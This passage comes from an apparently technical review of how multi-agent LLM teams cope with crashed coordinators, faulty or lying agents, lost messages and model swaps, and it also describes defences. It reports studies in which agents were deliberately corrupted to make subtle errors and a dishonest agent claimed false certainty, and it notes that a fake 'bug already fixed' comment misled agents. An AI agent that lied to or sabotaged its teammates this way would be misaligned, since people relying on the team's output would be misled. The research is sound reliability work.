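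Few published experiments remove a coordinator partway through a task and report the result separately. Dochkina's work, which includes the removal of a hub, is an exception. An experiment is hardly necessary to show that if only one agent can assign tasks and deliver the report, and the team has no replacement for it, the report will not arrive once that agent is gone. Teams lack good evidence on how quickly and how completely a replacement can take over.

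### A standby coordinator and a shared record

The simplest remedy is to start a new coordinator and give it the original task, but this throws away all completed work. Laws and Nita-Rotaru describe a better approach, in which the coordinator regularly copies its state to another agent, including the plan, the completed subtasks, their outputs and the subtasks in progress. If the coordinator crashes, the other agent detects this and starts a new coordinator from the copy. If nine of ten subtasks were complete, the new coordinator only has to finish the tenth.

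Suresh Babu and Agrawal give a longer list of what a coordinator needs to continue, including past actions, feedback from checks, earlier retries and the remaining budget. The last two are easy to forget, but without them a new coordinator may repeat failed attempts or spend the team's budget twice.

Storing the state costs little because it needs no calls to a language model. A standby that reads every message so that it can take over at once costs much more. If the coordinator accounts for 30% of the team's model bill, such a standby could add nearly another 30%. Both approaches need a way to detect the crash. In PANDA, agents contact each other at regular intervals, and if one does not answer, several others try to reach it too. Detecting a crash takes about 1.58 times the interval on average, or about 16 seconds for a ten-second interval, and the system then waits for a further period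 before declaring the agent dead.

A team can also keep its plan in a durable record outside any agent. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes recording every model output and tool response, because a restarted agent may not repeat its steps exactly. A restarted task can then reuse these records up to the point of failure. Meanwhile, tasks that do not depend on the failed one can continue.

A shared record can also reduce how often the team needs a coordinator. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes a system that alerts the lead agent when a task takes too long. The lead can reassign the task, but other agents can also claim it themselves, which could keep work moving while the lead is absent. But the record then becomes the hub, so the team needs copies of it on separate machines.

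### Electing a new leader

If no standby exists, the remaining agents can elect a new coordinator. Computer scientists have long used election methods for this, and Raft is one of the best known. Each election has a number, called its term. When a member hears nothing from the leader for a set time, it starts a new term, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. It becomes leader if it gets votes from more than half of all members, counting crashed members in the total. Any two majorities share at least one member, and each member votes only once per term, so a term cannot have two winners.

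Electing a new leader takes a majority, so a small team can lose only a few agents before it can no longer hold an election. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the standard rule that a group needs 2f + 1 members to survive f crashes, so a team of three can lose one and a team of five can lose two. If the five-agent compliance team loses its coordinator and two others, the remaining two cannot elect a replacement, even if they could have finished the report. A group using Raft cannot record new decisions without a leader, as *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) notes, so work that depends on those decisions has to wait.

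*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) adapts the method to language models. Any agent can become leader, every message carries the term number, and a new leader announces its term to the others. An ordinary program can cast an agent's vote, which is faster and cheaper than asking a language model to consider the candidates.

Winning an election does not give an agent the plan or the old coordinator's instructions and tool access. If the team elects the agent that writes the text, it also has to give that agent the shared record and the right to assign work. An election starts only when the coordinator stops responding, so it will not remove one that keeps sending out bad plans.

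### Splitting the role

A team can instead divide the coordinator's work, for example by giving planning to one agent and the final check to another. This limits what the team loses in a single crash, but it can make a crash more likely. If each agent has an independent 10% chance of failing, a team with one coordinator keeps it 90% of the time, while a team that needs both a planner and a checker keeps both only 81% of the time. Splitting therefore helps only if the team can replace each part or manage without it.

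PANDA offers two designs without a permanent coordinator. In the chain, each agent keeps a copy of the work it passes on until the next agent confirms it has finished and handed over its own part. If the next agent crashes, the previous one finds a replacement and sends the copy again. In the mesh, several agents propose plans, vote on them and revise the best ones until one remains. Every agent in the mesh keeps a full copy of the team's state.

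Joint planning makes the mesh slower. Without crashes, it needed 714 seconds for 200 questions, compared with 465 for the version with a coordinator and 463 for the chain. But the mesh was more accurate than the coordinator version, scoring 79 out of 100 compared with 74. When each agent could see only half of Wikipedia, the mesh took 1,038 seconds and the coordinator version 595. The chain avoids this delay but gives up parallel work, a loss that would probably matter more for long jobs than for short questions.

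*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) goes further and removes the leader from the choice of answer. Several agents answer the same question in parallel, and others score all the answers together. In designs that vote on one leader's answer at a time, a faulty leader can delay agreement or get a poor answer accepted. The leaderless design avoids this but requires several agents to do the same work.

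### Two coordinators at once

A coordinator that does not answer may only be slow or disconnected. Suppose it loses its network connection for two minutes, and the team starts a replacement after one minute. When the connection returns, the first coordinator has not received notice of the replacement, so it resumes its work. Both coordinators now assign tasks, and both may submit a report to the regulator. Distributed-systems engineers call this "split brain". Electing a new leader does not prevent it on its own, because the old leader may not have received notice of the election.

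Numbered messages solve part of the problem. In PANDA's chain, an agent attaches a higher number each time it resends work. The other agents remember the highest number they have seen and discard anything with a lower one. A team with a central coordinator can do the same with term numbers. If the replacement coordinator has term 5, the other agents ignore instructions from the coordinator of term 4.

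Term numbers protect only systems that check them, and the regulator's website does not, so it would accept both reports. The team can send every outside action through one program that checks the term first, though this program then becomes another hub. The team can also give the coordinator a time-limited right to act, like the expiring task locks described earlier. If the coordinator cannot renew the right, it has to stop before the right expires, and the replacement starts only after the right has expired.

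A tester should also pause the coordinator for longer than the time-out, let the replacement begin work, and then resume the original. Deleting the coordinator cannot reveal problems caused by its return. The team passes if it delivers exactly one report and no agent follows an instruction from the old coordinator after the new one takes over.

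## Choosing a communication pattern when agents fail

Losing a coordinator can do a lot of damage, but published tests disagree about whether connecting agents more evenly makes a team safer. In one study, teams with an agent in charge lost the least performance when a member made mistakes. In another, a search for resilient patterns produced one in which every agent had the same number of links. In a third, a flat team succeeded in 53% of tasks when messages were disrupted, while teams with a chain or a supervisor succeeded in about 3%. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies disturbed different agents in different ways and used "flat" and "hierarchical" for different arrangements.

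### One agent that makes mistakes

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six existing teams on programming, mathematics, translation and the grading of written answers. The teams ran GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and had one faulty agent at a time, which the other agents were not warned about. To make an agent faulty, the researchers either rewrote its instructions so that it would make subtle errors or corrupted its messages directly. By default, they changed a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message.

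| Structure | Teams | Faulty agent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (one-way handoffs) | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | the engineer or coder | 23.7 points |
| Flat (messages go both ways) | Camel, SPP | the assistant or programmer | 10.5 points |
| Hierarchical (an agent above others that confer) | MAD, AgentVerse | a debater or the solver | 5.5 points |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer. In MAD, a judge sees answers from two debaters, only one of them faulty, while in MetaGPT the faulty engineer writes the only version. The comparison therefore varied both whether an agent was in charge and whether a healthy agent did the same work as the faulty one.

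The programming results suggest that the second version matters a good deal. With GPT-3.5 and corrupted messages, MAD fell only from 62% to 54%. AgentVerse, the other hierarchical team, fell from 73% to 49%, losing about as many points as MetaGPT, which fell from 50% to 27%. The two flat teams lost slightly more on average than the two linear ones. Self-collaboration and SPP handled only programming, so on the other three tasks the linear and flat results each come from a single team. When the researchers switched to Llama 3.1 70B, the hierarchical teams still lost the least, but whether the linear or flat teams came next depended on the type of fault.

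A smaller test in the same paper compares the patterns more cleanly. Two teams of four GPT-3.5 agents answered the mathematics questions, one arranged as a star with a leader and three workers, and the other as a complete graph.

| Pattern | No fault | Rewritten instructions | Corrupted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 36% | 30% | 28% |
| Complete graph | 28% | 20% | 16% |

The star kept 83% and 78% of its performance, and the complete graph kept 71% and 57%. But the set has only 50 questions, so these drops amount to three or four correct answers for the star and four or six for the complete graph. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

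Kim, Gu and colleagues provide better evidence that checking limits errors. They measured how mistakes that arose in normal work spread through a team. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when members worked separately and pooled their results, but by a factor of only 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work first.

A central agent helps only if it works properly. In tests by Huang and colleagues, MetaGPT scored 22.0% on programming problems when its product manager was faulty and 26.8% when its engineer was. Camel scored 25.3% when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3% when the agent carrying them out was. Each gap is seven or eight problems out of 164.

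| Faulty agents in AgentVerse | Rewritten instructions | Corrupted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Solver only | 16% | 20% |
| Solver and critic | 14% | 14% |
| Solver and planner | 2% | 12% |

Adding a faulty planner did more damage in both columns. With corrupted messages the difference was a single question, but with rewritten instructions the team got one question right instead of seven. This fits the idea that a bad plan misdirects even the healthy agents, though the numbers are too small to show how much worse a faulty planner is in general.

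### Challengers and inspectors

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. A "challenger" is an ordinary agent also instructed to question the messages it receives. An "inspector" is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors before passing it on. They added both to Self-collaboration, which solved 76.2% of the programming problems when no agent was faulty.

| Self-collaboration | Rewritten instructions | Corrupted messages |
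|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Challenger | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 75.0% | 73.8% |

Together, the remedies recovered 96% of the loss from rewritten instructions and 93% of the loss from corrupted messages. The challenger achieved most of this without an extra agent, so it makes sense to try it first. The inspector becomes a new hub because it handles every message, and the researchers did not test what happens when it is faulty.

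Both remedies work only if another agent can see the error. On average, the six teams coped better with syntax errors than with code that ran but did the wrong thing. A comment claiming that someone had already corrected a bug could lead agents in all six teams to accept the faulty code. An obvious error sometimes improved the result, because it prompted agents to recheck the code and they also caught older mistakes. Checking does not compensate for losing an agent, as MetaGPT's results in the termination tests showed.

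### Random answers from any agent

In the ResMAS tests, any agent may give a random answer in any round, and a majority vote decides the final answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues first tested 30 random communication patterns on a chess task and found that resilience, measured as average retained performance, generally rose with the number of agents and links. More links also require more resources, so they looked for the best pattern with a fixed number of agents and links.

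Measuring one pattern directly can take hours, because the team has to answer every question at several error rates. The researchers therefore trained a reward model, a small neural network that uses the graph and a description of the task to predict whether a team will answer a given question correctly at each of five error rates, from 0 to 0.8. After training on about 80% of 7,936 examples, it was right on 86% of the rest.

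The pattern generator is a language model, Qwen2.5-7B. It first learned to write valid lists of links by copying random graphs. It then learned by reinforcement, proposing patterns that the reward model scored. The reward was the pattern's predicted resilience plus the share of permitted links it used, with penalties for a wrong format, the wrong number of agents or too many links. This training took 12 hours on eight GPUs, but the same generator can then be used for many tasks and team sizes.

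The last step revises each agent's instructions. The team answers 32 practice questions, and the software collects cases in which an agent corrected a mistake or abandoned a correct answer after reading its neighbours' answers. GPT-4o-mini uses these cases and the neighbours' instructions to rewrite the agent's instructions. The aim is to teach each agent when to trust its neighbours and when to keep its own answer.

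With agents running Qwen2.5-32B, ResMAS had the highest resilience in all 27 combinations of task, team size and number of links. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.002 to 0.091 and averaged about 0.03. The smallest leads may well be due to chance, but ResMAS would be very unlikely to lead in all 27 combinations if it had no advantage.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the pattern. On the mathematics task, a competing method that optimised only the pattern scored between 0.48 and 0.57. Two others that kept a random pattern and improved only the instructions scored between 0.72 and 0.85, close to ResMAS at 0.81 to 0.86. Both parts contribute, because resilience fell on every task when the researchers left out either the pattern design or the revision of instructions, but a tester with limited time should probably start with the instructions.

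The case for giving every agent the same number of links rests largely on one published example with ten agents and ten links. The two other patterns in that example left some agents disconnected, so it does not compare an even pattern with a central one that connects every agent. An even pattern does make sense for this fault, because when every agent is equally likely to fail and every vote counts the same, giving one agent more links only helps its random answers spread.

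Random errors are also easy to outvote. Suppose ten agents vote on a question with ten options, and four are right while six choose at random. A wrong option can match the right one only if at least four of the six pick it, which happens about 1% of the time. But if all six make the same mistake, the wrong option wins. Agents that share a model may well share mistakes, so the ResMAS results probably overstate how well a team would withstand ordinary errors. The study did not remove any agents, and it left teams with mixed models to future work.

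### Lost and altered messages

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, the agents are healthy and the messages between them fail. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues ran 100 tasks with three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) and three patterns:

- The sequential team is a chain of a planner, a worker, a verifier and an agent that makes the final decision.
- The flat team has the same chain and an extra link that carries the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent.
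- The hierarchical team has a supervisor that assigns the task to a worker and then checks the evidence and decides.

"Flat" here means a chain with a bypass, not a group in which everyone talks to everyone. The hierarchical team has one worker, so its supervisor, unlike the judge in MAD, has no second version to compare.

Under message faults, the flat team succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential team in 3.3% and the hierarchical team in 3.2%. The gap depended almost entirely on where the fault occurred. When the handoff of evidence to the verifier or supervisor went missing, the flat team's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than either of the other teams'. When a request or a tool's result went missing earlier, the difference was less than one point, because there was no evidence to send through the bypass. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected this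 final handoff of evidence, so the 53.0% reflects the choice of faults as well as the communication pattern.

A bypass also removes many failures that a team would notice, but few of the silent ones. Silent failures made up 19% of all failures in the sequential team and 52% in the flat team, although their rate per run barely changed. A flat team therefore still needs something to check what arrives.

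The researchers tested two such protections on 106 failed runs. Resending lost messages and blocking duplicates rescued 68% of them. Checking the evidence against a list of what the task requires, and fetching it again if something was missing or wrong, rescued the other 32% but none of the first 68%. The evidence has to be fetched again from its source, since a second copy of a corrupted message contains the same error.

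### Why the results differ

| Study | Central pattern | More even pattern | Fault | Better pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | a leader or judge above several agents | a group with two-way links | one agent does wrong work | central |
| Zhou, Liu and colleagues | several agents linked to one | the same number of links for each agent | any agent may answer at random | even |
| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues | a supervisor with one worker | a chain with a bypass | a message is lost or altered | even |

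The best communication pattern may depend on which agent fails, whether it goes silent or misleads the others, and whether a second route carries independent information. Comparisons within single studies are the best test of this because they keep the models and tasks the same.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of how the faulty agent's position affects a team. In one experiment, six of seven agents ran a weaker model (Llama 3 8B) and one ran a stronger model (Llama 3.1 8B). A small program used each model's internal activity to estimate how likely its answer was to be right, and each agent then adopted the answer of any neighbour with a higher estimate. When the stronger agent was at the centre of a star network, all the agents ended up with the right answer, compared with only 29% when it was at the edge.

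These figures are consistent with the stronger agent convincing only its direct neighbours. Counting the stronger agent itself, two of seven agents are right if it sits at the edge of a star, three if it sits inside a chain, and all seven in a complete graph. A star is therefore one of the best patterns when the stronger agent is at the centre and the worst when it is at the edge. But the team's final answer was correct in every pattern, because a program collected all the answers and chose the one with the highest average confidence. The pattern matters less when a reliable program collects every answer at the end.

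In the message study, the flat team's lead over the chain was larger when the final handoff went missing (66.5 points) than when it arrived with altered content (42.3 points). Presumably the deciding agent had only the good copy when the handoff was missing, but two conflicting copies when it was altered.

The evidence is strongest for independent routes. In a follow-up with 18 runs per condition, the flat team succeeded in every run when the fault hit only the verifier's route and failed in every run when it also hit the bypass. The chain succeeded in all 18 runs when it could fetch the evidence again by an unaffected route, and in none when the fault also hit the new copy. As with spares, a second route adds little protection if one outage can disable both.

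The explanation fits these results, but no study has varied all three factors together. The teams also choose their final answers differently, by a judge, a leader, a deciding agent or a vote. A fair test with the compliance team would compare a star with a complete graph, with the same program collecting the answers in both. In the star, the tester would make the centre silent in one condition and wrong in another, then repeat both with an ordinary agent. All positions are alike in the complete graph, so it needs only one condition with a silent agent and one with a wrong agent. An undisturbed run of each pattern brings the total to eight conditions. Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% in each disturbed condition would take about 750 runs in total, and showing that one pattern falls further than the other would take more.

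Designers must also consider how often each agent fails. Suppose the compliance team with a coordinator scores 88 if an ordinary agent is faulty and 30 if the coordinator is, while a debate scores 75 whichever agent is faulty. If all five agents are equally likely to be the faulty one, the coordinator version averages 76.4, slightly better than the debate. If the coordinator is twice as likely to be faulty as any other agent, the average drops to 68.7 and the debate is better. In that case, giving the coordinator a stronger model or an independent check could help more than changing the pattern.

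### Agents that may do anything

Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may do anything, including lying and sending different messages to different recipients. Around 1980, they proved that ordinary messages can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of the components are Byzantine. Tolerating f Byzantine components therefore takes at least 3f + 1 components in total, compared with 2f + 1 for crashes. A team of five can tolerate one Byzantine agent, and a team of seven can tolerate two.

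For example, suppose that in a team of three agents, the coordinator tells the records agent to submit the report, but the writer says the coordinator told it to wait. Either the coordinator gave conflicting orders or the writer is lying. The records agent can't tell which, so no rule lets it choose safely. Signed messages can settle this, because the writer could then show the order it received. Systems with signatures and a known limit on delays can therefore tolerate more faulty agents.

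Zheng and colleagues report that their method works with six faulty agents out of seven, far above the classical bound of one third. This does not break the bound, because their result measures accuracy on mathematics questions. The bound concerns when healthy agents are guaranteed to agree, whatever the faulty ones do, and the answer the healthy agents agree on can still be wrong.

The faulty agents in that study were also far from Byzantine, because they were weaker models that answered as well as they could and did not misstate their confidence. Each task had only ten questions, which the researchers chose because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. With GPT-4o-mini as the stronger model and GPT-3.5 as the weaker one, the agents were right on 59% to 70% of the mathematics answers before exchanging any messages. Even if the stronger agent was always right,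 the "faulty" agents must have been right more than half the time. The study is useful evidence that a team can often pick out a good answer among weaker ones, but it does not show that a team can withstand six malicious agents.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with teams of four strong agents, two weak ones and one that gave poor answers but always claimed complete certainty. On 30 common-sense questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model and a complete graph, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17%. In a pattern with fewer links, it fell from 83% to 39%. The complete graph had been one of the best patterns when agents reported their confidence honestly, but it also let the dishonest agent reach every other agent directly.

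The proposed alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what agents claim about themselves. In each round, an agent scores its neighbours' answers and its own. It discards the lowest-scoring answers that it rates below its own, up to the number of faulty neighbours it should tolerate, and then revises its answer using the rest. On the same questions and the complete graph, the strong agents went from 83% before to 82% after.

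The method needs a communication pattern that stays connected after every agent has ignored F neighbours, so the paper requires the graph to be (F + 1)-robust. A graph is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more links to agents outside that group. A star or ring of five agents is only 1-robust, so neither meets the condition for even one faulty neighbour. A complete graph of five is 3-robust and meets it for two. The condition guarantees only that information can still spread and that any answer an agent keeps will score at least as high as the worst-scored answer from a reliable agent, so it doesn't help an agent that scores answers badly.

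In one test, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol worked with three that lied about their confidence. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the majority answer among the honest agents was right 10% of the time with the older confidence method and 93% with Self-Anchored Consensus. But the honest agents had solved every problem before the discussion began, so a plain vote among all seven would have scored 100%. Six rounds of scoring and revising take 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a vote. Discussion is worth the extra calls only if healthy agents have something to learn from each other. The study covers teams of seven and nine agents, one type of lie and questions with a single answer, but not long jobs with tools.

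*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, the leaderless design described earlier, combines scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. A few extreme scores move this point much less than they would move an average. In one worked example with eight honest evaluators, the method chose a correct answer when up to six others were faulty. With seven faulty evaluators, it chose the saboteur's answer, although most evaluators were still honest. On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, the design scored 71%, compared with 64% and 50% for two ways of voting on a leader's answer. The paper did not run those two voting methods but assumed how highly the leader's answer would rank in each, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

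Agents can also fail to agree even when all of them are honest. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (*Can AI Agents Agree?*, 2026) asked groups of agents to settle on one of their starting numbers, with no reason to prefer any of them. The groups reached valid agreement in 41.6% of 600 runs. The rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B. Agreement became rarer as groups grew from four agents to 16. Merely warning Qwen3-14B that some agents might be malicious lowered its rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

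When the researchers added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid value. The models were small ones from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. But a simple program can pick one number from a list without discussion, so teams should leave this kind of agreement to ordinary software where they can.

### Matching the pattern to the failure

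Central oversight loses information even when it suits the failure, because each layer of agents passes on only part of what it receives. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates this loss with a mathematical model based on records of real agent runs. In the model, adding a middle layer between the agents that find information and the one that writes the answer keeps about 54% of the findings that would otherwise reach the final answer. The writing agent is also exposed to fewer errors, because it reads about ten summaries instead of, for example, 100 separate findings. A middle layer therefore suits work in which a false finding does more harm than a missing one. For the compliance report, which has to cover every rule, the lost findings could be the bigger problem.

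The table gives a starting point for each type of failure. A team that faces several types may need to combine measures, and should test the combination on its own tasks.

| Main risk | Start with | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary agent makes mistakes | a sound coordinator or judge that compares at least two versions; agents told to challenge each other | mistakes by the coordinator | Huang and colleagues: mostly consistent, but older models and small tests |
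| The coordinator or planner makes mistakes | several independent plans or answers, with a separate check to choose between them | extra cost and delay | Huang and colleagues on the damage; little direct evidence on the remedy |
| Any agent may give a random answer | even connections, revised instructions and a vote counted by a program | mistakes that many agents share | Zhou, Liu and colleagues: 27 settings, one main model |
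| A message goes missing | resending, or a second route that branches off before the likely fault | a fault that hits both routes | Zhou, Zhang and colleagues: strong for the three patterns tested |
| A message arrives incomplete or altered | a check against the required evidence, then a fresh copy from the source | a source that is wrong or unavailable | Zhou, Zhang and colleagues: good, but from smaller follow-up tests |
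| An agent stops | a restart or replacement, with saved work; a copy of the plan if it is the coordinator | an outage that also stops the replacement | the termination and crash tests described earlier |
| Agents may lie | dense connections, with each agent judging the answers itself | poor judgement and many model calls | Lee, Yun and colleagues: seven or nine agents, one type of lie |
| Healthy agents must agree whatever the others do | a formal agreement protocol run by ordinary software, with at least 3f + 1 members if messages are unsigned | it may agree on a wrong answer | mathematical proof |

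## Replacing the model behind some of the agents

Replacing an agent's model with one that is better at the job can still make the team worse, because the other agents depend on what the new model writes and the new model depends on what the old one left behind.

### What stays and what changes

When the model behind an agent is replaced, the agent keeps the same role, tools, logins, connections and wording of its instructions, but its skill changes. Zhu, Chen and colleagues showed in their coordinator experiment that this can matter a great deal in some roles.

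A new model can also format its output differently. Suppose the old model behind the records agent wrote "3 April" and the new one writes "04/03". The agent that compares records with rules may read this as 4 March and report a missed deadline.

The effect of replacing a model can look like a lack of skill. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) describes a team of agents that all ran a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters. Some of them, mostly the chairman, got stuck in reasoning loops, and 78 of 120 test sessions hit the 900-second limit. The team's score rose from 20.0 to 58.3 after the researchers blocked the marker that opens a block of reasoning.

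The new model may also interpret the same instructions differently. When asked to list "significant" incidents, the old model might have included every confirmed breach, while the new one leaves out breaches that affected only a few customers. The other agents then receive a shorter list without being told that the standard for inclusion has changed.

Finally, even if the text of the agent's history stays the same, the new model now continues from searches, assumptions and mistakes that another model made.

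### Which quarter of the team

A hypothetical larger compliance team has 32 agents. Eight of them hold key roles: the coordinator, four group leaders, the agent with access to the incident database, the final checker and the agent that assembles the report. The other 24 read documents and can stand in for each other. In this example, the report loses four correct findings for each key role a new model takes over and half a finding for each ordinary one, and these losses simply add up. The undisturbed team scores 90.

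| Which eight agents get the new model | Key roles among them | Expected score | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents only | 0 | 86 | 0.96 |
| A random eight | 2 on average | 79 | 0.88 |
| All the key roles | 8 | 58 | 0.64 |

All three tests replace 25% of the models. Repeating the random test would hardly ever produce the result in the last row, because only about 1.2% of random draws include five or more of the key roles. Dochkina reports that a team recovered after a quarter of its models changed, but readers need to know which agents' models were replaced to interpret that result.

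A single random set of eight is also an unreliable guide to the typical loss. In about 7% of sets there is no key role and the team loses four findings, while another 7% contain four key roles and the team loses 18. Testers should therefore draw a new set for each run, or at least use several sets.

### Separating the new model from the interruption

A full test varies the share of agents that get a new model, the roles of those agents, whether the new model is stronger or weaker, and whether it receives the previous model's history. Strength should be measured in the agent's role, because a model that leads on general benchmarks may be worse at extracting dates from incident logs.

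The damage may not grow steadily with the share of agents whose model is replaced. If every agent reads every other agent's output, a team of 32 has 496 pairs of agents. Switching eight agents to a new model creates 192 pairs with different models, switching 16 creates 256, and switching all 32 creates none. If most of the damage comes from agents misreading output from a different model, a complete replacement could do less harm than a partial one, but a test that stops at 25% cannot show this.

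If every test replaces the model behind a quarter of the agents, two choices each for role, strength and history give eight conditions. The tester also needs an undisturbed team and four controls, one for each combination of role and history, in which the same agents restart with their old model. Running each of the 13 conditions 93 times, which is enough to detect a fall from 70% to 50%, takes about 1,200 runs.

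These invented scores show why the restarts have to match. The undisturbed team again scores 90.

| Model after the interruption | Keeps the full history | Keeps only the files |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, restarted | 88 | 82 |
| New model | 80 | 81 |

With the full history, the new model scores ten points below the undisturbed team, two because of the interruption and eight because of the change of model. With only the files, it scores one point below the old model. The new model can evidently do the job, and most of the trouble comes from working with its predecessor's record. Without the restarts, a tester would see two similar scores, 80 and 81, and might conclude that history made no difference.

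When the new model is stronger, retained performance can be misleading. Suppose the old team scores 60 and a team that had the new model from the start scores 80. If the old team scores 68 after the replacement, its retained performance is 68/60, or 1.13. That looks like a success, but the team has gained only 8 of the 20 points available. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of the gap that a switch recovers, which here is 40%. This measure requires one more reference team, one that had the new model from the start.

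### A newcomer in a jointly trained team

Agents that train together adapt to each other's messages, so replacing one can disturb habits the team has learned. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TeamTR* with three agents that took turns writing into a shared text. The agents ran Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After 20 stages of joint training, the researchers replaced the smallest model with the newer Qwen3-8B, then continued training until stage 40. They measured accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition.

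Directly swapping the model immediately cut accuracy by 18.3 percentage points (18% in the paper's main text). The researchers then added remedies one at a time.

| Preparation (each row adds to the one above) | Immediate drop (points) | Accuracy at stage 40 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 58.2 |
| Same system prompt for every agent | 12.1 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning tags switched off | 8.7 | 73.1 |
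| Tool calls converted to one format | 6.2 | 76.8 |
| Newcomer aligned on 500 contexts | 2.9 | 85.3 |

For the last step, they collected 500 situations in which the old agent had to write something, and trained the newcomer on the old agent's output until the two behaved alike. The condition was

average over contexts s of D(π_old(·|s) ‖ π_new(·|s)) ≤ δ

π(·|s) is the set of probabilities an agent gives to its possible messages in context s. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The limit δ was 0.01 in the main experiments.

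In the paper's table, three changes to format and settings, none of which required training the new model, removed 12.1 of the shock's 18.3 points. The alignment, which the paper credits with nearly eliminating the shock, removed another 3.3. Its larger contribution was to final accuracy, which rose from 76.8% to 85.3%.

Xie and colleagues also report a gain of 27% on AIME24. This is the difference in percentage points between a careful introduction of Qwen3-8B (85.3) and a careless one (58.2), not a gain over the original team. To find out whether the upgrade was worthwhile, a tester would also need the original team's score after the same 20 extra stages with its old model.

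The recovery in this test includes further training, which a deployed team would not normally receive. Aligning a new model this way also requires being able to train it and read its probabilities, and the two models must split text into the same units, as these two did on 1,000 test strings. The paper's mathematical guarantee covers only the training updates that follow the replacement. The result is good evidence that settings and format matter, but weak evidence of how large the shock would be elsewhere, because it comes from one small team and mainly 30 problems.

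### Habits in the inherited history

An agent's history contains facts the new model needs, but also many examples of how the old model worked. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a new model inherits both. It covers a single agent, not a team, that works through several related sessions, such as purchases that must fit together and stay within a budget.

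They changed the model after about 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions, and compared the successor with the same model working from its own history throughout. For a habit such as the length of search queries, they calculated

shift = (v_after − v_new) ÷ (v_old − v_new)

The values v_old and v_new measure how each model behaves with its own history, and v_after measures how the new model behaves with the old model's history. A shift of 0 means that the new model behaves as it does with its own history, and a shift of 1 means that it matches the old model. For example, the old model might normally write queries of four words and the new model queries of ten. If the new model writes queries of five words after the switch, the shift is (5 − 10) ÷ (4 − 10), or about 0.83.

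Inheriting the other model's history changed the behavior of both models. In the shopping task, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentions the budget and checks its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. With the smaller model's history, it did both about as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model improved when it inherited the larger one's history. Part of this could reflect better purchases in the earlier sessions, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only runs with the same successes and failures before the switch. The effects were smaller but in the same direction.

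The best way to pass on the history depended on which model came first. The scores below are the average percentage of remaining tasks that the successor completed across shopping, travel planning and web search.

| Switch | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
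| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

Summaries helped the stronger successors, though they still did worse than if they had handled every session themselves. The weaker successor did about twice as well with the full history.

Ganz and colleagues found the same pattern when a single coding agent changed models in the middle of a task. They used 500 software problems and two pairs of commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The successor always received the edited files, but did not always receive the record of earlier work. A stronger successor with the full record recovered 47% of the quality gap in the Claude pair and 36% in the GPT pair. With only the files and a note that another agent had worked on the task, it recovered 64% and 84%, respectively. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, removing the record lowered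 its share of the gap from 50% to 28% in the Claude pair and from 79% to 53% in the GPT pair.

Their restart control suggests that a better model brought in to rescue a struggling agent may do better by starting again. When Opus continued from Haiku's full record, it passed 69% of the tasks at a cost of $1.61 per task. When it started again without Haiku's work, it passed 79% at $0.90 per task, including the cost of the discarded work. For the GPT pair, continuing was cheaper than restarting ($0.36 against $0.51) but still less accurate.

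The pattern did not hold on web-search questions, where the stronger GPT model recovered 96% of the gap even with the full record, perhaps because evidence from earlier searches is useful whoever found it. Even switching models for only the last turn of a conversation can affect results. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), this switch changed the success rate on one set of instruction-following tasks by between −8 and +13 percentage points, depending on the pair of models.

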